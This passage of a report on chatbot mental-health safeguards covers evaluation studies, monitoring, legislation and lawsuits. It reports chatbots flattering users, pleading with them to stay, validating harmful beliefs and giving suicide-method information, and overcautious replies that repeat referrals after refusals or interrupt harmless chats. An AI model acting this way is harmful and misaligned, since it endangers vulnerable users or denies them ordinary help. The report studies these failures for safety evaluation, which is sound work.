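Many of these safeguards change or remove something people are already attached to. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, quotes a teenager who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," after Character.AI began cutting off minors. Adults have reacted similarly. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users mourned companions whose personalities seemed to have changed overnight, and moderators of its Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained.

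Posts like these come from the most upset users, so they don't show how the typical user felt or how long the distress lasted. Users' grief also doesn't prove that the company should have kept the product. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for flattering people, and the model may have been worst for some of the people who missed it most. But abruptly taking away a vulnerable person's main source of comfort, even as a safeguard, can put them in danger, and a company should plan for that risk as it would for any other.

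China's measures require providers to give advance notice before they close a service, or prompt notice if that is impossible. Notice alone doesn't help much if the user spends the time dreading the date. Character.AI's gradual reduction over four weeks was a better idea, though that is a short time for someone with a long attachment to one character. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users take their history with them and giving them emotional as well as technical support as they leave.

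A company that decides to exclude minors could stop accepting new ones immediately, since they have no attachment to lose, and gradually reduce existing minors' usage limits over a few months. Some teenagers would then be exposed to the product for longer, so the company would have to remove the most dangerous features on the first day, such as romantic role-play and messages pleading with users to stay. It should also have people available to respond in the final weeks, when some users will tell the chatbot that they can't go on without it.

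## Testing safeguards before release

Before a company releases a new version of its chatbot, whether to protect minors or to replace an old model, it needs to know how that version responds to people in danger. A few good replies aren't enough evidence, because a model can answer the same message well nine times and badly the tenth.

### Building a test

A test starts with scenarios, each describing an invented person, their problem, and how much they will reveal. For example, a student might ask for help with an essay and mention in passing that she has stopped eating with her flatmates.

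Testers then need a way to simulate the student. They can send every chatbot the same scripted messages, so that any difference in the replies comes from the chatbots. But if a chatbot asks the student whether she is all right, the next scripted message will still be about the essay. Testers can instead have a language model generate her messages from a written profile. This allows her to answer the question, but each chatbot then gets a slightly different conversation.

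Clinicians or other practitioners should decide what a good reply must contain before they see any test replies. People can then score the replies, but scoring thousands of conversations this way is slow and expensive, so most recent tests use another language model to score them and have people check a sample.

Finally, the company should set a pass mark before it runs the test. Otherwise, with a launch date approaching, it could easily decide that whatever it scored, say 92%, is good enough. The published tests below compare chatbots with one another and don't set a pass mark for release.

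### From single messages to conversations

In early tests, researchers sent a model one message and scored its reply. In a 2025 study described by Peart and colleagues, Jared Moore and colleagues wrote short messages showing common mental health symptoms. In one, a user who has just lost their job asks a factual question whose answer could help them attempt suicide. On average, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the messages, compared with 7% for sixteen human therapists. The comparison with therapists helps show what score is realistic, but few later tests include one.

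A single-message test can't show whether a chatbot connects several hints, or what it does after someone turns down help. It may also make the task too easy. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues that gave three assistants the same messages about increasing suicide risk, either all in one prompt or as a five-turn conversation. The assistants intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time with the single prompt, but only 50% of the time in the conversation. However, the single prompt also included an instruction to consider all the earlier statements, which may explain some of the gap.

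Tests with longer conversations can reveal other weaknesses. In 15-turn simulations by Wei and colleagues, users gave culturally specific signs of suicidal intent. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%, still less than half.

### The same five cues, together or scattered

Peart and colleagues tested whether it matters how a person discloses distress. With three support workers from a community mental health service in London, they wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person wants help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend, making dinner from pasta and an egg, and budgeting after rent. They then added five cues that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of which mentioned suicide. Each set of cues came in a mild, medium and strong version, making nine scenarios. In the mild abuse scenario, the user mentions that their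 boyfriend likes to keep an eye on what they spend.

In one version of each scenario, all five cues came in message 21. In the other, one cue came in every fifth message, ending with message 21. In both versions, the model had received all five cues before it wrote the reply that the researchers scored. They repeated each version 30 or 100 times with six models and ran other conversations without cues, for a total of more than 7,400 conversations.

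The scale for replies had five steps: no acknowledgement of distress, sympathy only, a gentle suggestion to get support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers independently chose the step they would expect in each of 18 cases. They agreed on 15, and the researchers used the lower step for the other three. Scattering the cues lowered the step one worker expected in one scenario and changed nothing else.

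| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues scattered | At least suggested support, cues scattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

All six models did worse when the cues were scattered. The researchers had edited the combined message to read naturally, so they repeated the experiment with the cues copied word for word. The gap shrank somewhat for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 but remained in every model.

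The last column shows that a model could score 3% without ignoring nearly everyone. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support, but the support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 is more worrying because it failed to acknowledge the user's distress in 57% of conversations where the cues were scattered, compared with 1% when they came together.

The study probably overstates the failures somewhat, because it scored only the reply to message 21. A model that firmly told the user to see a doctor at message 11 and then helped plan a weekend away would have failed. The standard was also only a minimum, so a model that dropped every task to urge the user to get help would have scored perfectly. Peart and colleagues recommend adding conversations with mild remarks that give no cause for concern, even taken together, to catch models that interrupt people without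 good reason.

Differences in the instructions developers publish may explain the gap between them. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant must never override the user's request, while Anthropic's guidelines tell Claude to protect the user's interests and offer information they would want. Peart and colleagues suggest running one model under two system prompts, one telling it to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other telling it to help only with the request. A developer could run this test cheaply, and if the first prompt closed most of the gap, much of the problem could be fixed without retraining.

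The Claude models did best when cues were scattered, but in the audit by Nepal and colleagues they rarely repeated a referral that the user had declined. Model rankings therefore depend on what a test measures.

### Developers' own scores

Developers' own scores are much higher than most of those in the table. For example, OpenAI reports 93% for GPT-5 on delusions, psychosis and mania, and Anthropic reports 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 in longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5, scored only 59% and 3% in the table.

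These results can all be correct. OpenAI measured compliance with its own rules, and Peart and colleagues point out that the distress in the developers' conversations was clearly stated. The similar figures for Opus 4.5 (86%) and Opus 5 with scattered cues (87%) don't confirm each other, because the tests covered different problems and used different standards. A developer's score is most useful for comparing two of its own models on the same test. Outsiders can't tell what 93% means without seeing the conversations and the marking rules.

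### Users who answer back

Two larger tests use language models to play the users. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed by Spring Health, an American mental health company. The test has 100 invented users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

A judge model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. The first fault found in each area determines the rating for that area, so the developer can see what went wrong. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one provider's model cost about $220, which even a small company can afford. They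 report a grid of 20 numbers for each chatbot instead of a single score. This makes chatbots harder to compare, but it prevents a good rating for supportiveness from masking a failure to ask about suicide.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested an earlier version on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Clinicians gave the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", 24% of the time and "Best Practice" 31% of the time. According to the judge, the most common serious fault was failing to check properly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, which happened in half of the conversations. The judge also found that the chatbot failed to provide a valid round-the-clock crisis service in 12%. Two conversations included information about possible suicide methods.

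*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots treat users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the evaluation, which has 106 scenarios in 983 versions. When a chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the program copies the conversation so far, then continues both copies. The teenager agrees in one and declines in the other. This keeps the main advantage of a script, an identical history, while letting the user respond to the chatbot. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, half of them with a system prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage dependence.

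The overall failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it. With the prompt, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these rates are not shares of all replies, and testing more versions could only raise them.

The prompt worked best on behaviour it named. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion. But chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt. They still offered mental health diagnoses in 60% of the cases where that criterion applied. A company can't rely on an instruction to protect teenagers if the model doesn't detect that a teenager is in danger.

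Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against the chatbot's limits. When the teenager declined outside help, failures over emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it.

Mock and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. When the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan every step the criterion required, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it planned them all. Identifying the risk therefore helped little by itself. The cases in which models identified the risk may also have been easier, so better planning might not reduce the failure rate to 14% in all cases.

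### Testing the model or the product

Peart, Belli, Mock, Nepal and their colleagues all tested models through programming interfaces, so their results may understate the safety of a consumer app with added protections. They can also overstate it, since an app's memory or a character's personality may encourage bad replies. A small service that rents a model has to add its own protections, so interface tests are closer to what it will get.

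A team led by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested the public versions of companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, reports 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. They talked to Replika, four general-purpose assistants and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bully). A judge looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

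The researchers called harm "high-intensity" when the judge flagged at least five instances in a conversation. This happened in 85% to 92.5% of conversations with the Character.AI characters, and the therapist character had the highest rate. The rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 76.7% for Replika, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations.

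As in *SAFE-Teen*, recognising danger wasn't enough. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still reached the high-intensity level almost as often. Its rate of reaching that level rose from 65% for users with suicidal thoughts to 100% for users with a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. Testing only one of these stages would have missed both changes.

Testing the finished product shows what users would experience, but not whether the model, the character's instructions or a filter caused a failure. Before release, a company can also test the model on its own. If the model fails but the product passes, the product's safety depends on the added protections, which outside developers who rent the model won't automatically have.

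### Whether the judges are right

A company that tests its chatbot with an AI judge may greatly overrate the chatbot if it doesn't check the judge's ratings against clinicians'. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an early judge rated chatbots' behaviour "Best Practice" 88% of the time, while clinicians did so 46% of the time.

Narrower questions improved agreement in the later study by Bentley and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, individual clinicians scored 0.77 with each other, and the judge scored 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view. But the four models tested as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians considered most harmful, which are the most important ones for a safety test to catch.

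Other judges have had weaker checks:

- Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that their judge came within one point of human experts 84% of the time on a five-point scale, while two experts came within one point of each other 95% of the time. Averaging three judges did no better than using the best one.
- The judge in *SAFE-Teen* matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of cases, but most of those only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the quality of replies, agreement was 0.66 across 58 cases, slightly below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues treat as the minimum.
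- Peart and colleagues' judge agreed closely with one of the researchers on 80 replies (0.93), but no support worker checked it.
- In the Singapore study, six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour. Their approval doesn't show that the judge applied the definitions correctly.

A judge might also score models from its own developer too generously. Peart and colleagues used a Claude judge, and Claude models came top. However, Claude also came top in Singapore, where the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and a Claude judge in *SAFE-Teen* gave the lowest failure rates to other companies' models. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's lead, though using judges from two companies is still a sensible precaution.

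### When the experts disagree

Checking a judge against clinicians assumes that clinicians agree on what a good reply is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier, gives reason to doubt this. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. They differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD.

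The sharpest disagreement was about whether replies made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. A company that trained or tested its model against the average of those scores, 3, would be following a standard that neither psychiatrist held.

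The low figures partly reflect how the researchers measured agreement. Their statistic compares the differences between replies with the differences between raters, so it comes out low when most replies are of similar quality. On average, individual scores were only about half a point from the mean. But the choice of statistic can't explain a steady two-point gap over a reminder.

The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study may have agreed more because they answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicide. They also received feedback during the work, and all worked for the company that built the test. Their agreement shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would choose the same rules. In more than a quarter of their disagreements, one clinician had chosen "Best Practice" and another "High Potential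 for Harm".

When experts disagree, a company can require whatever they all consider essential, accept any reply within the range they consider reasonable, and openly decide the rest as policy, rather than averaging their views. Whether to remind users that they are talking to a machine is probably one of those policy decisions. People who have been through a crisis should also help to set the standard, because they know which interventions feel intrusive.

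### Whether simulated users are realistic

Simulated users do not always write like real people. Early versions in *VERA-MH* wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study found later versions mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote, and complained that the simulated users repeated themselves.

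Simulated users may not be as guarded as the designers intended. The clinicians' ratings of how openly these users disclosed their distress matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. If users reveal more than intended, the test will be too easy, and if they reveal less, a chatbot may lose marks for missing information it was never given. Someone should therefore read a sample of the conversations to check what each user revealed. *SAFE-Teen* used an automatic check for this. Clinicians rated its chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers took part in those checks.

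### A usable release test

A company could start with about 100 scenarios, roughly the number in both *VERA-MH* and *SAFE-Teen*. They should cover open statements of suicidal intent, passive wishes to be dead, self-injury, psychosis, cheerful mania and domestic abuse. At least 15 should be harmless, such as a novelist writing a death scene or a student complaining about exams. Where possible, each scenario should have versions in which the cues appear together or are scattered, and versions in which the user accepts or declines help. The company should keep some scenarios secret from the people who train the model, or the model may learn those specific scenarios.

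Safeguard tests need many conversations to rule out rare failures. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent conversations without a failure. So a perfect result in 300 conversations shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If 1% of the estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week got a bad reply, 18,000 people would be affected. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

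Repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one, because a model that handles it well once will probably do so again. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.2, ten scenarios run 30 times each provide only as much information as about 44 independent conversations. Even if the model passes every run, its true failure rate could be nearly 7%. A hundred scenarios run ten times each are equivalent to about 357 independent conversations, which lowers that upper limit to below 1%. The limit applies to the whole set, so a company that wants a similar limit for psychosis alone needs many more scenarios about psychosis.

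If the judge misses one failure in five, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, people will have to read about 50 false alarms per 1,000 conversations, which takes only a day or two. They should read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the others.

The company should write down in advance what would stop the release. These conditions would be a reasonable start:

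- A human reader confirms that even one reply encouraged suicide or gave information that would help someone attempt it.
- The upper limit on failures to respond properly to a clear statement of suicidal intent is above 1%.
- The new model does clearly worse than the current one on any group of scenarios.
- The chatbot meets the standard at least ten percentage points less often when cues are scattered than when they come together.
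- The chatbot interrupts more than 5% of harmless conversations with safety advice.

The exact percentages are judgments, and another company could defend different ones. At ChatGPT's scale, one unacceptable reply in 1,000 could mean 1,800 a week, which is a reason to stop a release at that rate even though doing so may seem harsh.

After fixing a fault, the company should test again with new scenarios. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of a perfect score in 300 independent trials. If the company runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one perfect score is nearly 40%.

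When a company stops a release, people in danger keep talking to the old model, so the company should put that model through the same test. If the new model fails to meet a limit but does better than the old one on every group of scenarios, holding it back protects nobody. The company could release it in stages and track the results, while sending conversations that show signs of danger to whichever model handled them best.

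## Monitoring after release and legal accountability

After release, a company can measure how its chatbot treats real users, not just invented ones, and find failures that no tester thought of. But most of the evidence is in private conversations, and the company rarely learns how a user was doing the next day.

### What to track

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
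| Unsafe replies | Score a random sample of conversations that show signs of danger | The sample leaves out people the classifier missed |
| Missed cases | Check a sample of conversations that the classifier didn't flag | Real cases are so rare that a small sample may contain none |
| False alarms | Check a sample of flagged conversations | Reviewers disagree about borderline cases |
| Referrals accepted | Count calls and texts that users start from the chat | Some hang up, and others call later from another phone |
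| Complaints | Give users, relatives and clinicians an easy way to report a problem | Isolated users may say nothing, and flattered ones may be satisfied |
| Serious incidents | Collect reports of deaths, suicide attempts and hospital stays | The company hears of only some, and can't be sure what caused them |
| Effects of an update | Give the old and new models to randomly chosen groups | Small changes need large samples |

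Missed cases are the hardest to count because they are rare among unflagged users. The classifier in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, missed 180,000 of the 1.8 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a week. That is about one in 6,600 of the nearly 1.19 billion unflagged users, so checking 10,000 of them at random would find one or two.

Sampling heavily just below the classifier's threshold works better. Suppose the 12 million unflagged users with the highest scores include half of the missed cases. A random sample of 10,000 from this group would contain about 75 missed cases. Each person sampled represents 1,200 users, so the company would estimate 90,000 missed cases in this group, plus or minus about 20,000. The other half have low scores, and the company will find few of them this way. It could find more by rereading the earlier messages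 of people it flagged later.

A company needs nearly 8,000 conversations from each of the old and new models to have a good chance of detecting that an update has raised the rate of unsafe replies to people in danger from 1% to 1.5%. Running both models at the same time is better than comparing one month with the next, because exams or news of a celebrity's suicide can change who is using the service and what they say.

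### Why a referral count says little

Suppose one chatbot shows a helpline number to 100,000 people, and 1% of them contact the helpline. Another shows the number to 40,000 people and asks what is putting them off, and 5% of them make contact. The second chatbot made 60% fewer referrals but led twice as many people to contact a helpline.

Repeated referrals also distort the count. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, some chatbots recommended outside help after nearly all of the user's ten refusals. Counting every repeat would record about eleven referrals for such a conversation, but only one for a conversation in which the chatbot refers the user once and then asks about their safety. The total could also rise because more users are in danger, because the classifier has improved, or because it is raising more false alarms.

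Accepted referrals are a better measure, although a person can reach a helpline and get no help. The company could ask willing users the next day whether they spoke to anyone and whether it helped. Many won't answer, as in the Koko trial, and those who don't may be doing worse than those who do. To learn about suicide attempts and deaths, researchers would have to link consenting users to their health records, as in the randomised designs described earlier.

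### Measuring without exposing conversations

An automated judge can measure most of these things by scoring sampled conversations and keeping only a short code for each, such as "clear risk, safety question missing". Reviewers then need to read only a few hundred conversations, with names removed, to check the judge's scores.

Published totals can still expose someone. If a small service reports 20 users at risk one day and 21 the next, anyone who knows who joined that day might be able to identify the additional user. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each total. The amount of noise depends on a parameter, ε (epsilon), which limits how much any one person can affect the published figure. When each user can change a count by at most one, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of √2/ε, or about 14 if ε is 0.1. This much noise makes no practical difference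 to a count of 1.8 million but makes a count of 20 too inaccurate to use, so small services would have to pool their figures or report less often.

For health outcomes, a trusted third party such as a university or statistics office could hold the linked data. The company would send it a coded identifier for each consenting user, along with the version of the safeguard that user received. A health service would send hospital and death records under the same codes. The third party would match them and release only totals, so the company would never learn who had been in hospital. England's OpenSAFELY project does something similar with GP records. Researchers submit their analysis as code, which runs where the records are stored, and receive only checked results.

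Saltz and Leibowicz list questions on which the industry has no agreement, including how to measure effectiveness over time and how to protect privacy in published results. They add that legal sensitivity and competition discourage companies from sharing information.

### Reporting serious incidents

A company often won't know that a user has died, so relatives, clinicians and coroners need a way to report a death and ask for the records to be preserved. They also need to know who is responsible. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* found no named person or board accountable for responsible AI on the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

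Incident reports are useful for working out what went wrong, for instance whether a classifier missed the danger or flagged it and nobody acted, but they can't provide a death rate. Near misses, such as a dangerous reply that led to no known injury, can reveal the same failures sooner.

The European Union's AI Act may require developers to report some deaths linked to chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which the Act defines to include deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. A company could argue that its chatbot didn't lead to a particular suicide, so a clearer rule would require a report whenever a plausible link exists and leave investigators to determine the cause.

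### Laws in force

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol online.

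From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and the protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". It can include only this information, so an operator can't use it to show how many people accepted a referral. The wording about prohibiting a response is also worrying, because a cautious company could read it as a reason to stop its chatbot from discussing suicide, though lawmakers may have meant only harmful responses.

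Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify whether a chatbot that fails to refer someone in ten messages has committed one violation or ten.

The law's definition of a companion chatbot includes any system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law may well cover it.

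An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The final text includes neither provision. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as another opponent.

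New York's companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Peart and colleagues say it requires developers to take reasonable steps to notice when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, respond to the danger, and direct the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls the private right to sue under California's law notable because it could lead to large damages claims. Peart and colleagues object that both laws apply only when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and so miss distress that emerges indirectly. New York's separate law on children and chatbots takes effect on 1 January 2027.

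Other states regulate chatbots that offer therapy. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, although licensed professionals may use it for supporting tasks. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of what users tell them. These laws have little effect on general-purpose assistants, even when users confide in them.

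No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harms to children or guard against those harms, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots and child safety, and OpenAI later set up an eight-person committee on users' wellbeing.

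China's measures on human-like interaction services require providers to complete a safety assessment before launching such a service or adding a similar feature to an existing one. Providers must also assess a service when new technology significantly changes it, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when the service may threaten national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins explain that the assessment covers, among other things, how the provider identifies users in extreme situations, responds to emergencies, handles complaints and fixes major safety problems. Provincial regulators review the reports each year, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

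Unlike SB 243, the Chinese measures make providers examine their safeguards before launch and again as they grow. But providers assess themselves, and Latham & Watkins mention no duty to publish the results. A routine model update might not count as a significant change, even though such updates have altered how chatbots respond after a user declines help.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act covers some generative AI services, such as those that let users share chatbot output with each other. Peart and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions. A forum post that encourages suicide can therefore trigger legal duties that the same words in a private chat with an assistant do not. If Parliament closes this gap, providers of these assistants would have to address and reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious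 self-harm.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025, and the case is still pending. In February 2026, San Francisco's Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including theirs, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

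The group of lawsuits has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July, when the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 by December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. No lawsuit over a suicide linked to a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict.

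States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. These suits may be easier to win than those brought by families, because a state can generally prove that a company misled consumers without proving what caused any one death.

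The best-known ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle with families over injuries to under-age users, including two teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it also means no jury weighs the evidence and no appeal court reviews the judge's reasoning.

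### What the families have to prove

In a negligence claim, a user's family must show that the company owed the user a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused the harm by doing so. Under product liability law, the maker of a product with a defective design or without a necessary warning may be liable even if it was not careless.

Product liability law traditionally applies to objects, so companies argue that a chatbot is not a product. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with a user's despair is harder to classify, because the company trained it into the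 model but it appears only in what the model writes.

Causation may be the hardest part. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to what others did earlier, though they make exceptions for hospitals and jails that have custody of someone at risk. In California, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one.

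OpenAI's answers to the Raine family address different parts of the claim. The company says Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, which bears on causation. The hundred or more referrals help it argue that it took reasonable care, but they don't excuse a later reply that encouraged him, if there was one. The argument that he broke the terms of use seems the weakest. Misuse mainly helps a defendant when nobody could have foreseen it, and OpenAI itself estimates how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week, which suggests it could have foreseen this use.

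Population statistics will rarely settle an individual case. Suppose ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 20%. If 81,000 users a year would have died by suicide without any such effect, as assumed earlier, that would mean about 16,000 more deaths. But for each of the 97,000 people who then died, the chance that ChatGPT caused the death would be only 0.2/1.2, or 17%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so families with only statistics could all lose even though the chatbot was causing thousands of deaths. Families can make a stronger case with a chat log that shows how a person's plans changed after particular replies.

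Violence against other people also raises the question of whether a company must warn someone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI flagged the attacker's account and failed to tell the authorities. In a case about a different shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

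These claims give companies a reason not to monitor for danger, since a flag is evidence that the company knew about it. The law can counter this by requiring monitoring. It could also protect reports of near misses, as American law does when hospitals send reports of errors to patient safety organisations. Most courts can't use those reports, but the patient's original records remain available.

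### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's suit. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the motion, in which the company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and defended the public's right to receive protected speech. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) reports that Conway rejected the argument "at least for now". She did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech, and other courts don't have to follow her decision.

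The defence deserves serious consideration because a company that could be liable whenever an upset reader came to harm might stop its chatbot from discussing Sylvia Plath or the history of suicide. However, a chatbot, unlike a novel, answers one person, whom the company may already have flagged. Legal claims about age checks, ignored flags or messages pleading with users to stay also do little to restrict ideas.

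Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for content that someone else provides. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the protection seems a poor fit, although a company could argue that the replies derive from other people's text and the user's prompts. Peart and colleagues report that no court had decided by October 2025 whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content.

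Families can partly avoid both defences by suing over design. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that in March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media after her lawyers focused on the platforms' features. This approach fits chatbots less well because the alleged injury often comes from the chatbot's words.

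### A general duty of care or detailed rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and companies that deploy their models. Both would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and says they have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

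A general duty is attractive mainly because it covers dangers that legislators didn't list. It could apply to a chatbot that congratulates a manic user or misses repeated hints of distress in a conversation about dinner. Neither failure would breach a rule about suicide hotlines. The duty could also require more as safeguards improve.

The legal standard of "reasonable care" is vague, and a company may not learn what it requires until someone has died. Clinicians face the same uncertainty, but a court can compare a clinician's conduct with what other competent clinicians do. Chatbot developers have no settled practice for a court to use in this way.

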